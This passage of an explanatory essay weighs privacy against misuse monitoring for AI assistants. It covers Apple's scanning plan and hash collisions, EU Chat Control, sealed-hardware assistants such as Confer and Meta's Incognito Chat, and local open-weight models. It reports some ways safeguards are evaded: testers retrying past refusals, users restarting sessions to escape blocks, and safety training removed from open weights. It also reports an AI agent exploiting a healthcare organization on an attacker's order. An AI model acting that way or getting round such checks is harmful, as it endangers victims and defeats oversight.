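Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure covered accidental false matches, but people soon began causing false matches deliberately. The iPhone's iOS 14 software already included a version of NeuralHash, and outsiders reverse engineered it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had produced collisions, pairs of different images with the same hash. They also released a toolkit for making more. Other researchers found two pairs of ordinary pictures that collided by accident in a public database of 14 million images.

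An attacker who knew the hash of a listed image could make an innocent-looking picture with the same hash. They might send 40 of these pictures to an enemy, or persuade thousands of protesters to upload them and overwhelm Apple's reviewers. Apple's second hash was meant to catch such pictures, and a reviewer who saw 40 harmless pictures would not report anyone. Such an attack was therefore more likely to waste Apple's time than to send innocent people to prison, although a reviewer would still have looked at someone's private photos.

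Offenders could also try the opposite trick, changing an abuse image slightly so that it no longer matched. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment on perceptual hashing in which researchers managed this for 99.9% of the images they tried, with almost invisible changes. A looser matching rule could catch the altered images, but it would flag far too many innocent ones for people to review. Evasion is the more serious problem for the plan, because the offenders most worth catching may be the most willing to alter their images. Scanning on the phone makes both tricks easier, since attackers can study the software at home and test it as often as they like.

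### Who chooses what to look for

The best-known objection in *Bugs in our Pockets* is that someone could expand the list of targeted images. Apple's cryptography limited what the company could learn using a given list, but it would work just as well with a list of protest photos.

Apple had anticipated this and planned to use only hashes that at least two child-safety organizations, under different governments, had submitted independently. Every phone in the world would receive the same list, so Apple could not single out one customer. Apple would also publish a fingerprint of the list, which users could compare with the one on their phone, and let auditors check how it had built the list. Reviewers would report only child abuse, and Apple promised to refuse any government that asked for more.

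These safeguards are fairly strong against secret tampering. If a government slipped a protest photo into one organization's list, Apple would discard it. A government that got photos into two lists would still need a target with enough matches and a reviewer willing to report them. The safeguards are much weaker against a government that openly passes a law, because the system then depends on Apple's promise. Abelson and colleagues argue that companies eventually have to comply with countries where they have substantial sales or staff, and that the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws that let them order companies to redirect existing scanners.

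They also cite the precedent of Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs from 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them.

Apple's system was much narrower than Green Dam. A government could demand a scanner even from a company that had never built one, but that company could argue that the demand was impractical. Apple would have had more difficulty making that argument with a working scanner already on its customers' phones. Abelson and colleagues add that a software update could extend the search from photos bound for iCloud to everything on the device, including text.

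### The cancellation

Apple postponed the system in early September 2021, after the collisions and widespread public criticism. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing its design and delaying the system, but concluded that even some of the best engineers in the field had failed to make client-side scanning safe.

Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. It explained why in an August 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group pressing it to detect and remove such images from iCloud. Apple argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could enable bulk surveillance of other content. The second reason was essentially the objection the plan's critics had made two years earlier.

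Apple kept a revised version of a companion feature, Communication Safety, which runs a classifier on a child's phone and warns the child before they view or send a nude picture, without notifying Apple. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, points out that this protects children from nudity, whereas scanning laws aim to catch adults who share abuse images. The feature can prevent some harm with little loss of privacy because it does not try to identify offenders.

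### Why image matching does not work for conversations

An AI assistant's provider can use hashes to check the images that users upload, but most of the harms it looks for are in new text. NeuralHash can recognize a cropped copy of a picture, but no organization could list every way to ask how to poison a relative, because the question can be asked in entirely different words, in another language or as part of a story.

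A simple substitute for the list would be a set of suspicious words. Europol, the EU's police agency, used about 5,000 drug and gun terms, including slang, in several languages. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner built this way would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A machine learning classifier does better because it can use context, but it still makes far more mistakes than an image hash.

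Apple's threshold would not solve this problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the rate Apple assumed for photos, someone who sent 30,000 harmless messages would get about 30 false flags. These flags would not be independent, since a novelist working on a murder mystery might trigger the classifier 30 times in a week. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the novelist would miss a real poisoner, who might need to ask only once.

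Reviewing flagged conversations with an AI assistant would also expose much more than reviewing flagged photos. Apple's reviewers could usually have confirmed an abuse image from a low-resolution copy, without seeing anything else in the account, but a reviewer may need to read a whole conversation to judge a question about poison.

If the classifier runs on the phone, users could also copy it and practice getting past it. Spam filters compare activity across many accounts, which a scanner confined to one phone cannot do.

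### The European Union's scanning proposal

European lawmakers have nevertheless considered scanning for new content as well as known images. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, often called Chat Control, that included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. By late 2026 negotiators had provisionally removed encrypted content from the proposal. The German news site netzpolitik concluded that this change should also rule out client-side scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*.

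The remaining dispute is over services without end-to-end encryption. At least nine governments want to let providers search for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance. Breyer (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* that talks on December 8, 2026 ended without a deal. Breyer campaigns against the proposal and blames the governments for the failure.

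In the meantime, temporary rules allow providers to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028. Amendments the Parliament adopted in July 2026 exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The rules cover services that carry messages between people, so they do not directly settle what an AI assistant's provider may scan.

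### Matthew Green's argument about AI on the phone

Detecting grooming requires software that can follow a conversation, and for years no software could do this well on private data. In January 2025 the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that technology companies were about to build such software for other reasons. His essay, *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, begins with assistants that read a user's email and messages to answer them, order food or negotiate with a lender. To be useful, such an assistant needs access to almost everything on the phone and must understand what it reads.

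An agent that can do this for its owner could also do it for the police. Green imagines investigators asking it whether the user might have abuse images, has written anything hateful in private notes or is cheating on their taxes. Officials could say this protects privacy, because no officer would look through the user's files and the police would hear only about people who were probably guilty. Apple's defenders had made a similar argument about a fixed list of images, but an agent can answer any question, so auditors would have no list to check.

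Green therefore thinks it makes little difference whether the model runs on the phone or in sealed hardware in a data center. Once a capable agent is in place, "the only question that remains" is who may query it, and Green is not confident that societies will let only the user do so.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, since a government would no longer have to ask a company to build a scanner from scratch. But technical design can do somewhat more than the argument implies. If an agent can send its answers only to the user, a government would have to get the software changed, and remote attestation with a public record of approved versions could reveal the change. Police who asked millions of agents about tax fraud would also receive a great many false accusations. Neither obstacle would stop a government willing to order the change openly and accept the mistakes.

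## Confer and Meta AI: an assistant whose operator cannot read the chats

In December 2025 Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched an AI assistant called Confer. People use it much like ChatGPT, but he designed it so that only the user can read the conversations. Three months later he agreed to bring the technology to Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp. In May 2026 Meta announced a chat mode in which it says it cannot read conversations either.

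Apple's photo plan would have flagged a small number of accounts to the company. The operators of Confer and Meta's private mode receive nothing about what users write, so these services come closer to complete privacy than any of the main consumer assistants. But the operators also give up almost every means of finding misuse.

### Why Marlinspike built Confer

Marlinspike mainly argues that a chat window "actively invites confession" (*Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*). People tell an assistant about their debts, illnesses and affairs because it replies like someone who is listening. Marlinspike compares advertising in such a product to paying a person's therapist to sell them things, and expects companies, governments or thieves to eventually use stored chats against the people who wrote them.

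Marlinspike has since become more critical of safety monitoring itself, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. The charge is harsh, since providers monitor chats partly to stop fraud and violence, but it is fair about the scale. Software that scores the messages of a billion people could later be used to search for something other than poison recipes, which was also the main objection to Apple's plan.

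Confer charges its users directly. At launch, free users could send 20 messages a day and keep five active chats, according to Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*. A $35 monthly plan removed the limits and added more advanced models and personalization.

### How Confer handles a message

Suppose someone asks Confer whether they should leave their husband.

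1. **The user's device makes the keys.** Confer uses a passkey, a sign-in credential that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. The device derives encryption keys from the passkey, so Confer's servers hold no password that could open the chats.
2. **The device asks for proof.** The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed hardware described earlier, and remote attestation shows which software is running there. The signed proof has to cover the TEE's own encryption key as well. Otherwise a dishonest operator could pass along a genuine proof while giving the device a different key, one that the operator could use to read everything.
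3. **The device checks the proof against a public record.** Confer publishes its code and, like Apple, lists its software versions in a tamper-resistant public record, called a transparency log. The device should send the question only if the software in the TEE matches.
4. **The model answers inside the TEE.** The question and the reply travel in encrypted form, so Confer's other computers cannot open them. Confer uses open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run.
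5. **Confer stores the chat in encrypted form.** The user can return to it later because their device can recreate the key. If they lose the passkey and every copy of it, Confer should have no way to recover the chat.

The log prevents Confer from secretly giving one targeted user a version that copies their chats, but this works only if somebody checks. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* notes that people "with the know-how" can check the code, which leaves most users relying on a few experts.

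### Running a large model in sealed hardware

Until recently, TEEs protected mainly ordinary processors, but large language models need graphics processors (GPUs). *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, describes a chat protocol that uses Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection. In its confidential mode, the H100 isolates the code and data on the entire chip.

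The Stanford design puts both the GPU and the ordinary processor in TEEs. The ordinary processor starts the model's computations and splits the readable text into the small pieces that the model works on, so the operator could read the question there if that processor were left open. On a rented machine, the cloud company may also supply some of the underlying software, so the researchers say that users need either a version of it that outsiders can inspect or their own replacement.

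Hazy Research describes the resulting protocol as fast. This is to be expected because a TEE, unlike fully homomorphic encryption, lets the model do its usual arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. The extra work is mainly checking the proof when a session starts and encrypting data as it moves between protected parts of the machine. For a long answer from a large model, this should be a small part of the total work.

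### What the operator still sees

Confer cannot read the question about the husband, but it can learn some things about the account and its traffic. It has to count each account's messages to enforce a limit of 20 a day, and it or a payment company needs billing details to charge $35 a month. Confer can also see through its network equipment when messages arrive and how large they are. That is enough to distinguish someone who sends a long document every Monday at nine from someone who types one short question at three in the morning.

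An operator trying to guess topics from this traffic, as in the *Whisper Leak* experiments, would have an advantage over an outsider watching the network because it can link the traffic to an account. Padding messages to standard sizes and sending them at regular intervals would make guessing harder, but both measures use more bandwidth or slow replies.

Meta also tries to hide which account sent a request. When someone uses its private mode, their phone sends the encrypted request through a relay run by Fastly, a separate company. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that Fastly can see who is sending a request but not what it contains, while Meta receives the encrypted request without the sender's identity. If the two companies cooperated, they could match requests to their senders. The security firm NCC Group identified this as a remaining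 risk after a 115-person-day review of an earlier WhatsApp feature with the same design.

The protection also does not cover chats once they are displayed on the user's device. The user can take a screenshot of an answer, and anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read a saved Confer chat.

### What users have to trust

Confer's users must trust that the chip makers designed the TEE correctly and are guarding the keys that sign its proofs. They also rely on outside experts to find mistakes in the published code, and on engineers to prevent side channels, which are unintended leaks through, for example, timing or memory use.

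The audits of Private Processing, the system behind Meta's private chats, show why this trust should be limited. Trail of Bits, another security firm, found 28 problems, eight of them severe. One could have let the software that manages the server read the protected memory. Christakis and Swire recount that Meta fixed all eight before launch. The fixes are reassuring about those flaws, but the audits also show that a well-funded company can publish a careful design and still make mistakes that would expose every chat.

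The transparency log can fail too. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log meant to let outsiders verify Meta's system. Thirty were still in their initial state and ten had never been set up, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). If the log was not recording new versions at the time, outsiders could not have used it to check which software was running. The findings do not show that Meta could read the chats.

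Researchers have also attacked the chips directly. Some attacks exploit side channels, and others require equipment attached to the server's memory. Chip makers have issued fixes for many of the software attacks. They usually respond to the physical attacks by saying that they do not design these products to resist someone with physical access to the machine.

That reply is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring for a Meta AI user, because the servers are in Meta's own data centers and Meta is one of the parties the TEE is supposed to keep out. The protection therefore depends partly on locks, cameras and honest employees. Reading a chat is still harder than at an ordinary provider, where an authorized employee can open it. An attacker would have to tamper with particular machines, and the relay makes it hard to know which one will handle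 a given person's chat.

### The dispute over "end-to-end encrypted"

Knodel and colleagues, cited earlier, object to treating TEEs as equivalent to end-to-end encryption. To read a message Alice sends Bob on Signal, someone who controls all the servers would still have to break the cipher, which would take an unrealistic amount of computing power. Someone who finds a flaw in a TEE does not need to break a cipher, because the text is already readable inside. Both systems may work perfectly for years, but they fail in different ways, and a user who hears the same name for both would reasonably expect the same protection.

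Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) take a similar view in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They start from secure messaging's assumption that a conversation is private to the people in it.

Marlinspike sees Confer as continuing earlier work on messaging. The encryption protocol that Marlinspike designed for Signal also protects WhatsApp, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*. In a post about the Meta agreement, which appears in Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Marlinspike recalled bringing that protocol to WhatsApp ten years before and promised to do "the same thing again, for AI chat". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also likened the company's private mode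 to end-to-end encryption.

Christakis and Swire make the best argument for this side. They write that whether a system is end-to-end encrypted depends on which parties count as the ends. If the end is the TEE rather than Meta as a company, the message stays encrypted from the phone to the TEE, and nobody in between has a key. But they accept that this guarantee is weaker than the one between two people, and they call the arrangement "operator-blind processing".

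Their term is more accurate. Most people who ask whether a chat is encrypted want to know whether the company can read it, and on that question Confer is much closer to Signal than to ChatGPT. But "end-to-end encrypted" also implies something about how hard it would be for the company to start reading chats, and in that respect Confer differs greatly from Signal.

The dispute matters more when the assistant reads other people's messages. Alice chooses to share her own words when she asks Confer about her marriage, but if she asks an assistant to summarize a WhatsApp conversation with Bob, his messages also enter a TEE in a data center, possibly without his knowledge. Bob had agreed only to rely on encryption between two phones.

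### From the Meta agreement to Incognito Chat

Under the March 2026 agreement, Confer remained independent while Marlinspike worked to integrate its privacy technology into Meta AI. Confer had a private design that Meta lacked, but it depended on models that others had published. Meta was developing its own advanced models and had billions of WhatsApp users. Muffett, a security engineer and longtime advocate of encryption, predicted a "safety regulatory meltdown".

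Meta announced Incognito Chat on May 13, 2026, for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) contrasts it with other companies' incognito modes, whose operators can still see the questions and answers. Meta says it never has a readable copy of the chats, so it would have none to give a court.

Meta's announcement credits its own Private Processing system and does not mention Confer, so the public cannot easily tell how much of Marlinspike's technology is in the product.

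The release was gradual. According to TechRepublic, Meta's launch page still said in mid-August that the feature would arrive over the coming months. By September 1 the German portal freenet was recommending it to readers with embarrassing questions, in *Was Du schon immer wissen wolltest* (2026). Meta also promised Side Chat, which lets users ask Meta AI privately about a WhatsApp conversation with someone else. WhatsApp had begun testing it by July, according to Sobotka's *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (2026). A feature like Side Chat would bring Bob's messages into the TEE.

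Incognito Chat accepts and produces only text. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context, so someone who discusses a long illness has to explain it again each time. A private assistant can retain context, as Confer does with encrypted storage, but Meta chose the simpler and more cautious design.

Meta has not taken the same position on all its products. On May 8, five days before the announcement, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages, saying very few people had used it. Some outside observers suspected that the reason was instead pressure from police and child-safety groups. Christakis and Swire suggest that Meta may be keeping WhatsApp highly private while accepting more moderation on Instagram, where people are more likely to meet strangers.

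### Apple's and WhatsApp's systems compared

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, almost a year before Meta introduced Private Processing, and Christakis and Swire consider the two designs essentially the same. Both run a model in sealed hardware, have the user's device verify the software first, and delete the data after answering. Meta first used Private Processing to summarize WhatsApp messages and suggest replies, and later extended it to whole conversations with Meta AI. The main difference is whom the user has to trust. Apple designs the phone, the server chips and the software, so if Apple were dishonest, the researchers who inspect its published code would be among the few outside checks on it. Meta relies on chips from AMD and Nvidia, so it does not make the hardware that signs the proofs used to verify the software, but a flaw at any of several companies could expose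 the chats. To attract outside scrutiny, Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) to publish parts of the system and pay researchers who find flaws in it.

### What Meta has said about safety

WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the assistant would first try to steer a user who asks about something harmful toward helpful information, then refuse, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely" (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). Users have to confirm their age, because Meta does not allow children under 13. Because the mode is text-only, nobody can use it to generate or alter images of child abuse.

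These safety checks can all run inside the TEE. Meta trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate safety classifiers can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Christakis and Swire list several of these classifiers, including Llama Guard 2, which checks both questions and replies. Their source is a Meta post about the older Llama 3 model, so the current set may differ. Meta receives neither the question nor the classifier's verdict.

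The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* acknowledges that Incognito Chat limits human review of flagged conversations and makes personalized advertising harder, but argues that Meta was right to accept both. A large part of its argument is that by giving up a source of advertising income, Meta provides better evidence that it means to keep its privacy promise than a privacy policy would.

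But Meta may also benefit from knowing less. Many lawsuits against AI companies depend on what the provider knew about a dangerous user. Christakis and Swire point out that careful monitoring creates records that a plaintiff can use against the provider, while a company that cannot read its chats has none. A plaintiff could still argue that Meta should have built a safer product. Courts and regulators would then have to examine the model's training and the thresholds of its classifiers, because they could not examine how Meta handled a particular conversation.

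### What a sealed service can and cannot do about misuse

An assistant whose operator cannot read the chats can refuse a question about how to poison someone about as well as an ordinary assistant can. If its classifier wrongly flags a novelist's request, the novelist doesn't get an answer, but the operator's staff don't read the manuscript.

Blocking persistent offenders is harder. Christakis and Swire note that an assistant can temporarily stop responding to someone who keeps trying to get around its safeguards, and that this can happen entirely inside the TEE. But Incognito Chat doesn't retain a session after it ends, so a user could get around the block by closing the app and starting a new session, unless the phone or another part of the system keeps a record of the block.

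An operator can still limit how fast people use the service. If one Confer account sends thousands of messages an hour, Confer can slow it down or close it without knowing what the messages say. This makes large-scale spam harder, but it doesn't stop someone who needs only one good answer to do harm.

Users can also report a conversation, which sends it to Meta in readable form. Reports could reveal that the assistant has given someone dangerous medical advice or encouraged them to hurt themselves. They are unlikely to expose someone who uses the assistant to plan a poisoning, because that person has no reason to report a helpful answer.

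An operator that cannot read a user's chats cannot investigate that user. If a worried sister tells Confer that her brother is planning an attack, Confer can suspend his account but cannot check his chats to see whether she is right. If the police bring a warrant, Confer can give them only billing records and encrypted files, though they may still be able to search the brother's phone. Christakis and Swire add that investigators today have location records, cloud backups and many other sources, so they can still investigate after losing one kind of evidence. This is a good answer when the police already have a suspect, but a weaker one when the conversation would have been the first warning.

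The operator also cannot link accounts by what their users write. If a gang used 50 accounts to write different parts of the same investment scam, an ordinary provider could notice the shared phrases and ban all 50. Confer might notice that the accounts share a payment card, but a small company's accounts might share one too. Meta would know even less, because its relay hides who sends each request.

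Misuse that the operator never learns about may cause the slowest damage. Without logs of new tricks for getting past its safeguards, the operator of a sealed service has to wait until a tester, a journalist or a victim describes them. Confer has no readable version to learn from. Meta also runs ordinary Meta AI chats that it can read, and it can use what it learns there to improve the sealed version. This is only a partial solution, because people with something to hide have good reason to choose Incognito Chat, so the ordinary chats may not contain the tricks that matter most.

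## Open-weight models run on the user's own hardware

Open-weight models, the kind that Confer runs in a data center, can also run on a user's own computer, because anyone can download their parameters, or weights. No company then operates the assistant, so the user doesn't need to be convinced, as users of Confer and Meta do, that the operator cannot read their conversations.

Suppose someone downloads a model to a laptop, turns off the Wi-Fi and asks how to tell their boss about a cancer diagnosis. The laptop does all the computing, so neither the question nor the answer leaves it. An eavesdropper has no encrypted traffic to analyze, and the user doesn't need to verify any remote hardware. The developer sees nothing, whatever the person types, which meets the strict definition of complete privacy.

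Because an open-weight model runs on the user's own hardware, no provider can log the conversation, flag it, ban the user or call the police. If a user asks how to poison a relative, the developer will never know. This lack of oversight mostly harms victims, but sometimes it harms the user. A hosted assistant may alert the parents of a teenager in distress, while a model on the teenager's laptop can only reply to the teenager.

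### Where the privacy ends

Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, are far too large to run on a laptop. Ollama, an app that many people use to run models on their own machines, offered Kimi K3 only through the cloud, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. On the day of the model's release, seven companies were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone who uses one of these hosts again has a provider that can read and monitor their chats. But a user who dislikes one host's monitoring can switch to another and keep the same model.

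Even a fully local chat may leave a record on the computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found that Ollama keeps a plain-text history of prompts typed at the command line, and that LM Studio, a similar app, saves complete, time-stamped conversations to disk. Police who seize an unlocked laptop after a crime can read these files and may still find evidence in them. A violent partner who knows the password can read them too. For someone hiding their plans from a person they live with, a temporary chat on a hosted service could be safer.

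### What the hardware allows

A good laptop can now run a capable model. The programmer Simon Willison tested Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The model is a single 17 GB file. Working offline, it built a web page for drawing labeled boxes on photographs (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*).

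The main drawback was speed. The laptop produced 15 to 30 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 74 for one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. At its default setting, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes, but the bicycle was not drawn as well.

Qwen 3.8 27B scored only a point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on a widely used index of ability, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). The score probably overstates the small model's ability somewhat. In a 2025 study of models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, the research group Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks.

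The largest open models need much more powerful hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, about 90 times as much as the Qwen file. AMD has fitted it onto eight of its data-center chips, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a full deployment. A hospital or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent such machines, but very few individuals could keep them at home.

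### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the leading open models by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each one's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

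Other measurements suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare a model for public questions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. It predicts that China's open-weight developers will run short of money first, possibly before the end of the year. If they do, the gap could widen again.

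The gap in hacking ability matters more for safety. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it with 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and with simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish without help. One of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

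AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on separate cyber tasks and from almost seven months earlier in attacks on networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for a newer version, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

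### What oversight remains

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. These refusals still work for people who use the model unmodified, including many who ask a dangerous question on impulse. But anyone who has the weights can often undo this training easily, according to AISI, and can then share the altered copy. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

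Testing before publication is more important for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If OpenAI discovers that ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, it can add a filter or withdraw the model. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

It is hard to tell how much of this testing happens. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the summary published with the weights, gives scores on more than 40 capability benchmarks but no safety test results. A voluntary White House program reviews some closed models for cyber risks but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

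Licenses do little to prevent misuse. A developer can forbid harmful uses, but it cannot see what people do on their own machines, and a contract is unlikely to deter a fraudster. The developer may also care more about commercial terms. The main restriction that Willison quotes from Kimi K3's license requires companies selling access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in a year.

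### Defenses outside the assistant

Most serious crimes require more than a conversation, so other institutions may be able to stop them later. Someone who writes a scam letter with a local model still needs the victim to send money, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer or call the customer to ask who the money is for. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Both checks work equally well whether the criminal used ChatGPT, a local model or no AI.

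These checks also collect information about innocent people, but usually less than chat monitoring does. The bank already has a record of the payment and does not need to see the customer's private conversations with an assistant. A false alarm may lead to a phone call and a day's delay for the customer.

These defenses work well only if everyone uses them. Rejecting a DNA order offers little protection if another company will fill it without checking. Some harms also have no such checkpoint. A man who plans to attack his former wife with a kitchen knife may never place a suspicious order or make an unusual payment, so his conversation with an assistant could be the only warning.

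In cybersecurity, potential victims control their own defenses. They can install updates, limit what each account can reach and watch their networks for intruders, and open models can help. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, told The Next Web that this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

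### Attackers are already using open models

In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were using automated hacking software, designed for authorized security tests, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Illegal resellers sell access to a hosted model without the provider's permission.

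The AI-driven attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited known weaknesses. The NCSC also said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Fast attacks on many targets leave plenty of traces for defenders to find, and the officials judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks they had seen.

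The attackers do not need the newest models or much skill. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents, and some of them use older open models from DeepSeek. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

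### Does monitoring only move offenders elsewhere?

These cases support an argument against monitoring hosted assistants, which is that it reduces ordinary users' privacy without stopping serious criminals. Careful offenders can switch to a local model, so the provider is left reading the chats of people who have nothing to hide or who did not think to leave.

In the earlier example of a billion users, the detector caught 990 dangerous people and wrongly flagged about a million harmless ones. If half the dangerous users move to local models, the detector catches only 495 but still flags the same million, so the share of flags that are correct falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000.

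The NCSC's finding shows that attackers have an alternative to monitored models, but it does not show that they chose it because of monitoring. Price could explain the choice just as well. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cases of groups switching to open models after a provider banned them would be better evidence, but Johnson describes none.

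Safeguards on hosted models also give honest users a reason to switch to open-weight models. Moonshot AI ran Claude Fable 5 on 80 programming tasks, some related to cybersecurity. The model refused one, and its safeguards passed 13 to a fallback model. A security researcher whose requests are repeatedly refused or rerouted may prefer an open model even if they don't object to being monitored.

**Many offenders are careless.** The romance scammers and fake law firms that OpenAI banned in February 2026 were using ChatGPT even though they could have downloaded a model for free. People in a rage or a crisis are even less likely to set up special software first. The bans prove that monitoring catches some offenders, but OpenAI can count only those it finds, so the share that has left ChatGPT is unknown. The Argentine case suggests that carelessness will protect the public less as the tools improve,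 because an attacker can already get good results from an open model with crude instructions.

**The strongest models are hosted.** The measured gaps of roughly three to ten months support this. So does the illegal resale trade, since criminals would have little reason to pay for access if free models served them equally well. A provider can still monitor resold access because the requests pass through its machines, although the account may identify only the reseller. This reply is convincing for attacks that need the best available model, but much weaker for a romance scam, which a model running on a laptop can probably write well enough.

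If only hosted models can find a new kind of software flaw, defenders have some time to fix it before open models catch up. AISI regards its four-to-seven-month gap as a short window of this kind. The delay does little for people whose software isn't updated in that time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

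The last two replies justify monitoring the strongest hosted models, particularly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They do little to justify scanning everyday chats on a hosted model that is no more capable than one a good laptop can run. Whether that scanning is justified depends mainly on how many offenders are careless enough to stay on the hosted service, and on whether catching them justifies the loss of privacy for everyone else who uses it.

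## When assistants' providers report users to the police

OpenAI and Anthropic can tell the police what a user has written, which nobody can do when the model runs on the user's own laptop. According to police and press accounts, both companies did so in 2026. OpenAI also faced dozens of lawsuits over an 18-year-old user it had decided not to report, who later killed eight people in a small Canadian town.

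### From a flag to a police report

Suppose a man types late at night that he is going to kill his landlord.

1. **A classifier flags the message.** OpenAI describes its own process as a mix of "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Anthropic runs classifiers that each look for a specific kind of rule-breaking as the conversation happens.
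2. **A reviewer reads the chat to judge whether the man is serious.**
3. **The company decides whether the case meets its threshold for a referral.** If it does not, the company can still warn the man or ban his account.
4. **The company contacts the police.** As noted earlier, it generally has to identify the man and share some of the chat.

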